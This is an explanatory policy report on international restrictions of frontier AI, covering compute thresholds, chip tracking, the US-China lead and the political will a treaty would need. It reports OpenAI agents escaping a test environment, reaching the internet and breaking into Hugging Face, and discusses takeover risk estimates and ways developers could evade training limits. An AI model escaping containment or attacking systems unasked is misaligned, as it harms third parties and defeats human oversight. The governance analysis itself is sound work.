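# Restricting advanced AI development internationally: which steps are feasible at low, moderate and high political will, and in what order

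## What an international restriction would limit, and who would have to agree

An international restriction on advanced AI would be an agreement between governments to limit how capable AI systems become or how quickly they improve. It would apply mainly to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of the day and the work of building their successors. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published a full draft of such an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they expect it to end in human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. (The US administration also uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for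 all AI.) They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that stops work towards superintelligence until it can proceed safely, but admit that the political will for this does not exist.

People who want restriction have different reasons. Some fear losing control of AI, because developers do not write a model's goals by hand, and a capable enough system with the wrong goals might permanently disempower humanity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Others worry more about misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or about instability, since an AI advantage that weakened nuclear deterrence could tempt a state to strike first.

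Opponents reply that a restriction would have serious downsides. Amodei, who wants to slow down, still rejects stopping, partly because AI might cure most major diseases within five to ten years. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has argued that with China only six to nine months behind, "every month counts"; 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes the remark to dispute it. A third objection is that a government that tracks chips, training and researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept that danger but think the present course is worse, since it could leave superintelligence under the control of between one and ten people. This argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is near.

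### Training, inference and chips

A modern AI model is a set of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training is the automated process that sets the weights, first by having the model predict text and later by having it practise tasks. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both need computing power, or compute. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it uses. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (a two followed by 25 zeros) to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 two years later.

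Computation on this scale requires AI chips, which are processors specialised for the purpose. Hardware is commonly counted in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single one running at full speed would need more than 600 years to train GPT-4. Developers therefore use many chips at once. According to MIRI's Peter Barnett in *The Closing Window* (2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can then run it.

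This difference in scale is the main reason proposals focus on training. A site with tens of thousands of AI chips is very expensive and uses a lot of electricity, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few such places. The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A finished model is much harder to control. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, and a government that deleted a dangerous model could hardly prove to a rival that it had kept no copy. Containing such a model would require monitoring every small cluster able to run it.

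But the line between training and inference has become less sharp. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026. Much of that work consists of running the model, so it is harder for an inspector to tell training from inference than it was in the days of GPT-4. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it run for longer, which a cap on training would not limit.

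### What governments could restrict

The most direct limit is a training threshold, the amount of compute, measured in FLOP, above which a developer must report a training run, seek approval for it, or not carry it out. MIRI's draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. This threshold is deliberately strict because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous.

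A training threshold is of little use if governments do not know who has the hardware, so the draft also limits the possession of chips outside monitored sites. The cut-off is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An owner just under that cut-off, running the chips at half their top speed, would need about four years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Better algorithms undo this. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take a twenty-seventh of that, and the same sixteen chips could train it in under two months. Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, at which rate the same reduction would take well under a year. The plan would therefore also restrict some research, chiefly work on more efficient general-purpose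 training. Scientists will probably like this part least, and Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They think it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but that reasoning fails once AI systems can do the research themselves.

Governments could also restrict the release of models, by requiring tests first or by forbidding developers to publish the weights. Publishing weights is close to irreversible, since anyone can keep a copy. Holding a model back mainly helps against misuse by outsiders. It does much less about what happens inside the company, where staff can still use the model to build the next one. The ChinaTalk article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore treats release delays as a separate policy from slowing development.

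Any of these limits can be loose or tight, and the overall aim can be pacing, a pause or a halt. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities, a pause stops it for a set time, and a halt stops it until stated conditions are met. Amodei wants pacing, and thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states might get ahead and that it is possible to build AI safely. Amodei runs a company, and a halt would freeze its main business.

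Scher and colleagues want to halt advanced AI development, potentially for decades. Before lifting the halt, they might require a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they favor preparing for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is and leaders can always end the halt early. Pacing AI development also depends on noticing danger in time, and researchers have no reliable way to predict when a dangerous capability will appear.

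Barnett argues that a government needs largely the same machinery to slow AI development as to halt it, because either way it must know where the chips are and be able to check what they are being used for. Governments could start building that machinery before deciding which of the two they want.

### Who would have to agree

The United States and China are the first countries that would have to agree, because most frontier development happens there and either could undermine the other's restraint. A country that slows down alone risks falling behind economically and militarily. If the fear is losing control of AI, it also gains little safety by stopping while a rival continues. Barnett concludes that lasting restraint of almost any kind requires international verification, meaning ways for each government to check that the others keep their promises.

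Other countries matter because they help make advanced chips or host them. Nobody can now make the best chips in quantity without companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Malaysia and Singapore host data centres where Chinese companies rent American chips that they are not allowed to buy. Pressure on such hosts can work. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours.

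If the United States and China stopped, other countries might take the lead. Scher and colleagues expect that the two governments could get nearly every other country to join by offering security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses or, failing that, by imposing sanctions. This forecast assumes that both governments are by then thoroughly alarmed about superintelligence.

### How much time one or two countries could buy

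Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a US pause. Under a US-China agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere, the next closest developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Both figures come from a comparison of countries' models in 2025, and much has changed since.

The six-month figure has held up fairly well. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The gap then seemed to narrow. In July NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put China's best open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, only four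 to seven months behind. That month Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached third place in a widely used ranking of models. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released new models, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In November Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months in hacking and related skills. Further US curbs on chip rental and copying might widen the overall gap to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

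Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. This much-quoted figure is compatible with a lead of several months, because even a small difference in performance can take months to make up. Unreleased models probably matter more to the estimate. American companies often keep their strongest models to themselves for some time, and ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead to account for this. If the US paused today, China would therefore take something like six to nine months to match the best existing American models.

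Slowing AI development would not obviously produce more delay than stopping it. Suppose the American lead is seven months and American companies work at half speed while China carries on as before. China then draws level after fourteen months, rather than the seven it would take if the companies stopped. But the Americans make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so the net delay is still seven months. Slowing down spreads the lead over a longer period, and adds delay only if Chinese progress slows too.

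There is a serious argument that an American halt would slow China too. Chinese companies save effort by following closely behind American ones, above all through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about half that, and the think tank attributes the difference to distillation. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so on this reckoning copying is worth two doublings, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. If the Americans stopped, China could still catch up with existing models but would have nobody ahead to copy. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares the Chinese labs to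 a water-skier, who may at moments go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without necessarily losing its lead.

It is unclear how far to trust this argument. ChinaTalk acknowledges that direct evidence on the value of distillation is scarce. China also has a large share of the world's best AI researchers, and averages are a poor guide to sudden advances. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress. Still, the argument weakens the common claim that any American slowdown would hand China the lead. It supports pacing better than a long halt, because a follower working alone would still catch up eventually.

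The estimate of a couple of years for a US-China pair has had less scrutiny and may be too long. On Epoch AI's index, Mistral Medium 3, released by the French company Mistral in May 2025, scored about the same as an Anthropic model from October 2024. That score is uncertain enough that the model may have been only about as capable as the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Mistral, the leading European developer, may therefore have been anywhere from seven months to two years behind the Americans. A third country would be slowed by having far fewer chips than either leader and, once both had stopped, no new models to copy, but it could start from the open-weight models that Chinese companies have already published.

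These periods are short for what people want to do with them. A US pause falls short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for unless China also slows. A pact between the two countries might provide that much time. Neither comes close to the decades that Scher and colleagues think alignment could need, which is why their draft requires enforcement everywhere.

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all backed some form of slowdown, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to agree to one, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Meanwhile, chips are spreading and algorithms are improving, which makes a later agreement harder to enforce. The next question is what governments can usefully do before a treaty is possible.

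## How political will is defined, judged and changed

What governments can do before a treaty depends on how much they are willing to sacrifice, which is usually called political will. The term is vague, and people mostly use it to explain why a government failed to act. In *Defining Political Will*, Post, Raile and Raile (2010) quote an earlier description of it as "the slipperiest concept in the policy lexicon" and then try to define it in a way an analyst can check. They define it as the extent to which key decision-makers are committed to a particular solution to a particular problem. By this definition, a government's political will can differ from one measure to another. It may be eager to test AI models for hacking skills but have no interest in capping their training.

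Post and colleagues set four conditions for political will. Enough decision-makers must support a measure for it to pass and take effect. They must agree on what the problem is and have it on their formal agenda. Their support must be genuine. They must also back roughly the same solution, which must have some chance of working.

Counting the decision-makers means identifying who could block the measure. An ordinary US law needs majorities in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, and in practice it often needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The count can change midway. During the health-care reform of 2009–10, the Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat in a special election in Massachusetts. They completed the reform only because the House passed the Senate's version and the Senate then agreed to changes through a budget procedure that requires a simple majority.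 In most authoritarian states, a major policy change also requires several people or bodies to at least acquiesce, but outsiders have trouble identifying them, which makes China's political will harder to judge than that of the United States.

Commitment is the hardest condition to check because nobody can observe an intention. Post and colleagues suggest looking at indirect signs, such as whether leaders assign money and analysts to the problem, whether they make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, and what the people they answer to want. They also list ways governments pretend to act: adopting a stopgap, dismissing an official, passing a law and then not funding it, or studying an issue "to death".

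This list is a problem for anyone who favours small early steps on AI, because a government that only wanted to look busy would also choose studies, reporting rules and new advisory bodies. An office for inspecting AI data centres might be serious preparation or a way to delay a decision. Its budget, staff and right to see unreleased models would be better evidence of which it is than the speech announcing it.

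Procedure can sometimes make up for weak political will. In the 1980s most of the US Congress agreed that the country had too many military bases, but each member fought to save the one at home. Congress therefore set up a bipartisan commission to list bases to close. The president had to accept or reject the whole list, and Congress could stop the closures only by blocking all of them, so no member had to vote to close a particular base. The method worked because people already agreed on the problem, which is not yet true of AI.

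### "Not feasible now" and "not feasible"

Opponents of a treaty often call it infeasible, and the word can mean several things. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, start from the rough idea that something is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They distinguish a categorical test, which asks whether an outcome is possible at all, from a comparative one, which asks how it ranks against the alternatives. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, states both as probabilities. An outcome O is feasible in the categorical sense if some person or organised group could take an action A that gives it any chance of happening:

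P(O | A) > 0 for at least one available A.

Its degree of feasibility is its chance of happening given the best action that anyone could take:

feasibility of O = P(O | best available A).

Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, make an outcome impossible. Soft constraints, such as economic systems, institutions, culture and other people's motives, only make it less likely, and all of them can in principle change.

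Some hard constraints are temporary. A person who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it today, but could take a class and speak it later. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) defends taking time into account in this way against critics who find it incoherent. If an AI agreement depends on a monitoring device that nobody has built, two willing governments still cannot sign and enforce it this year. If the device exists but one government is unwilling, the agreement could become possible in a week. People call both agreements "not feasible now", but only engineering work begun years earlier can remove the first obstacle.

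Lawford-Smith also counts other people's motives, but not a person's own, as a constraint on what that person can achieve. Refusing to do a task therefore does not make it infeasible for the person who refuses. Politicians tend to blur this distinction. A US president who calls an agreement with China infeasible is making a claim about what China would do if Washington tried to reach one. A president who simply does not want the agreement should say so instead.

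Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that Washington makes its best offer and a 20% chance that China would accept it. The agreement's feasibility for Washington is then 20%, but the chance that it comes about this way is only 2%. A forecaster needs the 2% figure, while an adviser to the president needs the 20% figure because the president is deciding whether to make the offer.

This way of thinking could make almost anything look feasible. For example, every country could do its part to end poverty, and poverty would end if they all did. Lawford-Smith resists calling that feasible because the countries have no reliable way to act as one. A worldwide halt to AI development faces the same problem. She also asks whether an outcome would last as long as its supporters intend. A halt of several decades is less feasible by that test than a one-year pause, even if both could begin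 on the same day.

Silva also discusses the philosopher David Wiens's objection that two goals may be feasible separately but not together, because money, institutions and motivation are limited. Silva replies that we should judge each goal by itself first and consider combinations later. That is a reasonable method, but Wiens's point still matters in practice. A Congress with time for one AI bill a year might choose a bill on chatbots for children and leave the reporting of large training runs for another year.

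### Low, moderate and high will

From here on, political will means only the will to restrict AI, so a government can spend heavily on AI and still have low will. Will is low when governments accept reporting and preparation but no limits on capability. It is moderate when at least one leading government accepts binding limits that require it to give something up. It is high when the United States and China both accept limits, inspection and enforcement.

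A domestic step needs the support of one government, while a joint step by the United States and China needs the support of both. The chance of a joint step therefore cannot be greater than the chance that the less willing government accepts it. If the US government had a 60% chance of accepting mutual inspection and the Chinese government had a 20% chance, the chance of an agreement would be at most 20%. Winning over more Americans would not raise that limit unless it also made the Chinese government more willing to accept.

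A government may be much more willing to act jointly than alone. *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a paper published by the British government, recommends treating what looks like a lack of will as a collective action problem. Two governments might both prefer mutual restraint to a race but keep racing because each fears being the only one to stop. In that case, they need assurance about each other's conduct, and warnings about the dangers of AI will not help much.

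It is unclear whether the United States and China would each rather win the AI race or have both sides slow down. If each would rather win, verification alone will not bring them to an agreement. They would first have to value winning less, perhaps because they came to believe that the winner could not control the AI it had built.

### Plans for different amounts of will

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts plans for reducing misalignment risk by the political will they require and the time they would provide (*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, 2025). Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and gives researchers about ten years for safety work while capabilities rise slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years, which developers use to make their systems safer. Plan C applies when governments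 do little and the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work. In Plan D, even the company is mostly uninterested, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody is trying to reduce the risk, and the most useful thing to do is build political will.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one forecaster's judgements, but if they are right, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut the total risk by about 0.7 percentage points. Greenblatt still concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies make the decisions. This conclusion depends on how likely each plan is as well as how safe it would be, so someone who thinks governments can change course quickly should put more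 effort into Plan A than Greenblatt recommends.

Plan A requires high will. Plan B requires moderate will if the US government compels its companies to use their lead for safety, and less if it only holds back foreign competitors. The remaining plans are those still available when will is low.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four trajectories based on what governments might do about AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development and later use them. In the "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. In "Light-Touch", governments leave most decisions to companies. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold back because they expect rivals to attack any project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher rate the dangers of each trajectory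 as follows, where "lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

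The ratings come from researchers who already favour a halt, and other people would fill in the table differently. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be hard to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI and is "not a complete strategy". They also say that Light-Touch would bring quick economic gains and is easy because it is the default. They think it cannot last, mainly because governments will step in once AI becomes important enough to their armies and economies. Sabotage would require security at AI projects to be good enough to keep out terrorists, yet poor enough for rival states to see what is going on and interfere.

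MIRI described the situation in April 2026 as close to Light-Touch.

The two schemes differ on what more political will would do. On Greenblatt's scale, more will means more time and less risk. But a US National Project would also need enormous political will, and Barnett and Scher think it would be among the most dangerous courses available. A frightening incident may therefore fail to bring about the restriction many people hope it would. A government that has just watched an AI system break into its networks may decide to negotiate, but it may equally decide that it must own the most powerful such system first. The incident's effect will depend as much on what leaders believe it was about as on how much it frightens them.

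When political will is low, MIRI would start with an "off switch", the infrastructure that Barnett thinks is needed both to slow AI development and to halt it. MIRI calls it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology if it wants to.

Some governments would probably dispute that, because whoever can stop AI development can also decide who may continue it. A government that distrusts its rival will worry about the switch well before anyone uses it. Still, the switch should be easier to agree on than a halt, because it doesn't commit anyone to halting.

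### Where will stands

By September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies were asking for slower development. According to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), Anthropic had called in early June for slowing or suspending development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the same day Altman and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, said they agreed.

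A chief executive who asks for rules that would also bind competitors gives up nothing until the rules arrive. Some of the companies' other moves required more of them. Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access to its systems as employees have, whatever its competitors did, and Altman made a similar promise. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public before 2027 because of safety concerns. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had announced in August that it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of the hacking risk. An updated Astra was still among the strongest models available to the public by December.

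Critics suspect the companies' motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. He added that they faced huge liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. His reply is fair to a company that could slow down alone and does not, but it is weaker as an answer to the worry that a competitor would take that company's place.

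President Trump rejected calls for AI safety rules three times in three days, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). In Ireland he told reporters that warnings about AI were exaggerated. He conceded that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but said the United States must stay ahead because "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president, and blamed what he called a "sick conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China.

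Trump objected to new rules and to slowing down, but he was not saying that the government should leave AI companies alone. He wrote that it already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over them, and The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* quotes him claiming credit for stopping Amodei, among others, from doing bad things. Vice President JD Vance said that the companies' plea for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse", but also that the administration wanted to regulate AI "smartly", according to Black Enterprise's *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States, and wanted companies to take the lead on safety.

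These people do not meet the second of Post and colleagues' conditions, agreement on what the problem is. Amodei fears losing control of AI, Trump and Johnson fear losing a race, and Vance suspects large companies of seeking an advantage over small ones. A measure would probably have a better chance if the White House could present it as protecting American security, or as giving the president more leverage over the companies, than if it were presented as a slowdown. American political will for binding limits on AI capability was low in September.

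El Financiero reported that Beijing seemed no more willing to accept a slowdown. The terms it might accept later are largely guesswork. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses two commentators who doubt that China would ever sign a deal that locked in American superiority in AI. One thinks China might accept equality, but the other expects Washington to insist on staying ahead, in which case no terms would suit both countries. Mowshowitz concedes that this is a serious difficulty, but answers that peace treaties, too, often contain concessions that looked impossible until the parties signed. He also says, rightly, that the debate needs more Chinese perspectives.

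Public alarm is also an uncertain sign of political will. Berkowitz described a "sudden surge of public and congressional outrage" in the week of Amodei's essay. But Raile, Raile and colleagues argue in *Defining Public Will* (2014) that public will requires more than a majority opinion, because people must also agree on the problem and the remedy and be resolved to keep acting together. A voter who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may want protection for jobs, fewer data centres or a treaty with China, and may still choose a candidate based on food prices.

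### What changes will, and what holds it back

Three events in 2026 did much to change the debate. In April, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. In September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Berkowitz credits his resignation with bringing the safety debate to the wider public.

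The swarm attack on Hugging Face prompted Amodei's call for a slowdown. He warned that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a much larger event than the Hugging Face intrusion. People who already worried about AI saw the intrusion as an early warning, but it did not persuade the president.

American politicians most often cite rivalry with China as the reason for going fast. Money is another reason. Berkowitz finds it hard to imagine companies holding back with so much at stake, particularly when they are unsure whether competitors will do the same. The administration has also tied its economic promises to building data centres, according to The New Republic. Many people also reject the premise behind slowing down. Some critics point to earlier failed predictions that AI would replace radiologists.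 Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence is probably near, accepts that anyone who disagrees should oppose an agreement built around it. In such cases, people who blame a "lack of political will" overlook an honest disagreement about the facts.

By mid-September the incidents had led to many more statements than rules. In early August the US government began a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, but AFP reported that its scope remained unclear and that observers doubted its effectiveness. Johnson rejected an emergency session of Congress to regulate AI. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct about keeping AI under human control, which did not bind anyone else. But only two months had passed since the intrusion, and legislation is slow. US health-care reform, for example, was on the agenda in the early 1990s, largely disappeared, and became law in 2010.

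Political will can also rise very fast. Mowshowitz points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments soon took steps they would have dismissed in January 2020, such as closing businesses, keeping people at home and handing out trillions of dollars. He thinks better planning in January and February would have been extremely valuable, even though most people then considered the premise crazy. The comparison is limited because Covid was killing people in large numbers and each government could act without its rivals' consent. A joint restriction on AI would need two governments to become alarmed about the same thing at about the same time.

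The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes detailed scenarios, includes such a change in its proposal. In July 2026 it called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group's *AI 2040* describes a deal between Washington and Beijing, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains where the political will is supposed to come from. In the scenario, several more shocks like Mythos convince the US government that it cannot control events while the race continues, but its analysts warn that China would carry on if America slowed down alone. AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the new policy follows in 2029. Without a deal, the group expects superintelligence in 2030. On these dates, governments would find the will only about a year before superintelligence would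 otherwise arrive, which leaves very little time to design inspections from scratch.

Governments would then have to sustain their political will. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's post, a member of the group put the chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10%, and the chance that the deal itself would collapse or badly weaken by then at "more like 50%". If these guesses are roughly right, fading commitment threatens an agreement more than successful cheating does. Post and colleagues describe how commitment usually fades in domestic policy: people feel satisfied that something has been done, or lose interest once they see what a lasting solution would require. Governments may therefore have only a short time after a shock to adopt demanding measures, and the measures they can adopt in that time are mostly those already prepared.

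## How to decide which steps come first

A government that wants to prepare before it has the will for a treaty can choose where to begin by asking four questions about each step: how much political will the step needs, how long it takes to prepare, which later steps depend on it, and whether the government could make up for delaying it.

The order of steps should depend on how long each takes to prepare, as well as how much political will it needs. Two presidents could draft a joint declaration in a week once they wanted one, so that step can wait. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that technology to show inspectors what a rival's AI chips are doing would take one to two years to get ready. Engineers can start on it before anyone agrees to a limit, and they should start by 2027 to be ready if governments change course in 2029, as they do in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Marsh, in *Early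 US policy priorities for AGI*, likewise urges US policymakers to begin with the measures that need a long lead time.

The four tests sometimes conflict. If reversibility were all that mattered, governments would restrict AI research first, because nobody can unpublish a more efficient training method. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan wants roughly that, with legal penalties for spreading new knowledge about learning algorithms. A member of the group replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to the idea if the political will appeared. There is currently too little political will for such restrictions, even if they passed the other tests.

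### From counting chips to limiting training

The easiest way to see which steps depend on others is to work backwards from a training limit. Suppose the United States and China agree to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Each then has to check what the other's chips are doing, and inspectors cannot do that without knowing where the chips are. Software that reports a chip's use does not remove the need to locate it because, as Scher and colleagues note, an owner can decline to install the software. Governments start the search with owners' reports, which they can compare with manufacturers' sales records, satellite pictures and electricity use. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, which is hard to hide.

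A reporting rule alone would miss the chips that matter most, because owners of smuggled chips are unlikely to declare them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

A gap early in this chain makes the later steps harder. If inspectors can find the chips but cannot tell training from inference, the two governments may have to switch the chips off and let each other confirm that they are off, which would stop people using the AI models they already have. Marsh expects AI companies to lobby hard against such a plan because it would take away their main source of revenue. If a monitor could reliably tell training from inference, data centres could keep serving customers under the same training limit. Engineering work done while political will is low can therefore reduce the political will needed for a limit later.

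The timetable in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement shows how much must be done before an agreement takes effect. The sooner a cluster could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the earlier its deadline for registration. Ten thousand H100s could reach that total in just over a day, so the authorities must be monitoring clusters of that size on the first day of the agreement. A thousand H100s would take twelve days and must be registered by day 10, while a hundred would take about four months and must be registered by day 100. The smallest covered clusters, with just over 16 chips, have two years. But Scher and colleagues assume that before day one the authorities are already tracking every cluster above 1,000 chips, have buildings ready for chips that must be moved, and have trained the staff. Governments that started without these preparations would miss the first and most important deadlines.

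Some of this work can happen in parallel. A laboratory can develop a monitor using a few chips while intelligence agencies look for chips held elsewhere. Marsh recommends starting now on both a chip registry and a kit for converting data centres to run approved models but not train new ones.

### What governments could lose by waiting

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. The paper describes fifteen developments in four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

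| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Owners find ways to fool chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer inference | Training spread across small clusters; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Development; release; models that spread by themselves | | |
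| Politics | | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Barnett's main worry about hardware is smuggling. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Legal sales also disperse chips, and governments may hoard them if they expect a ban. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them and a new manufacturing process has historically taken decades to mature.

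Even if governments knew where every large cluster was, a developer might evade training limits by splitting one training run among many small clusters, each below the cut-off. Governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic between them, though a skilled developer might disguise it. They could also lower the cut-off, but that would require a much more intrusive search.

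Some of the political obstacles are very large. A war between the United States and China would rule out even basic diplomacy on AI. People who come to depend on AI at work and in their personal lives may also oppose any limit on it. Yet Barnett rates three of the five political obstacles as reversible. A government that refuses inspections this year might accept them after an election or an accident, but a model that thousands of people have downloaded cannot be recalled. This is a good reason to protect the technical conditions for an agreement while the political conditions are missing.

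The ratings are one researcher's judgement, with no dates or probabilities, and "reversible" covers problems that might last for decades. The spread of chips may also become less of a problem as old chips wear out and make up a smaller share of the total. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share, which seems right for as long as the chips work.

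### When a model can do the research itself

More than half of the other developments on Barnett's list could lead directly to a "catastrophically dangerous" model, which Barnett defines as one that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help develop another model that would, or be modified to do either. A model might become good at AI research well before it could threaten anyone directly, so this definition sets the threshold for danger much earlier than most people would.

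Until such a model exists, governments can concentrate on large training clusters and a fairly small number of skilled researchers. Afterwards, any cluster able to run the model can do AI research. If that research produces more efficient training methods, successors need less compute, and governments have to keep lowering the training limit. Inspectors would no longer learn much from interviewing human researchers to check that they have stopped. Governments would have to monitor inference as well, either by picking out forbidden work among billions of ordinary requests or by confirming that chips run only approved models. Marsh's conversion kit would help only while every approved model was poor at AI research, because a converted data centre could use a good one to do that research.

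A developer also could not safely train the model, see what it could do and then delete it, because a rival would have no proof that every copy was gone. Training a frontier model normally involves copying its weights onto many chips and saving many intermediate versions. Barnett adds that the developer could extract the weights from supposedly secure hardware far more easily than an outside spy could.

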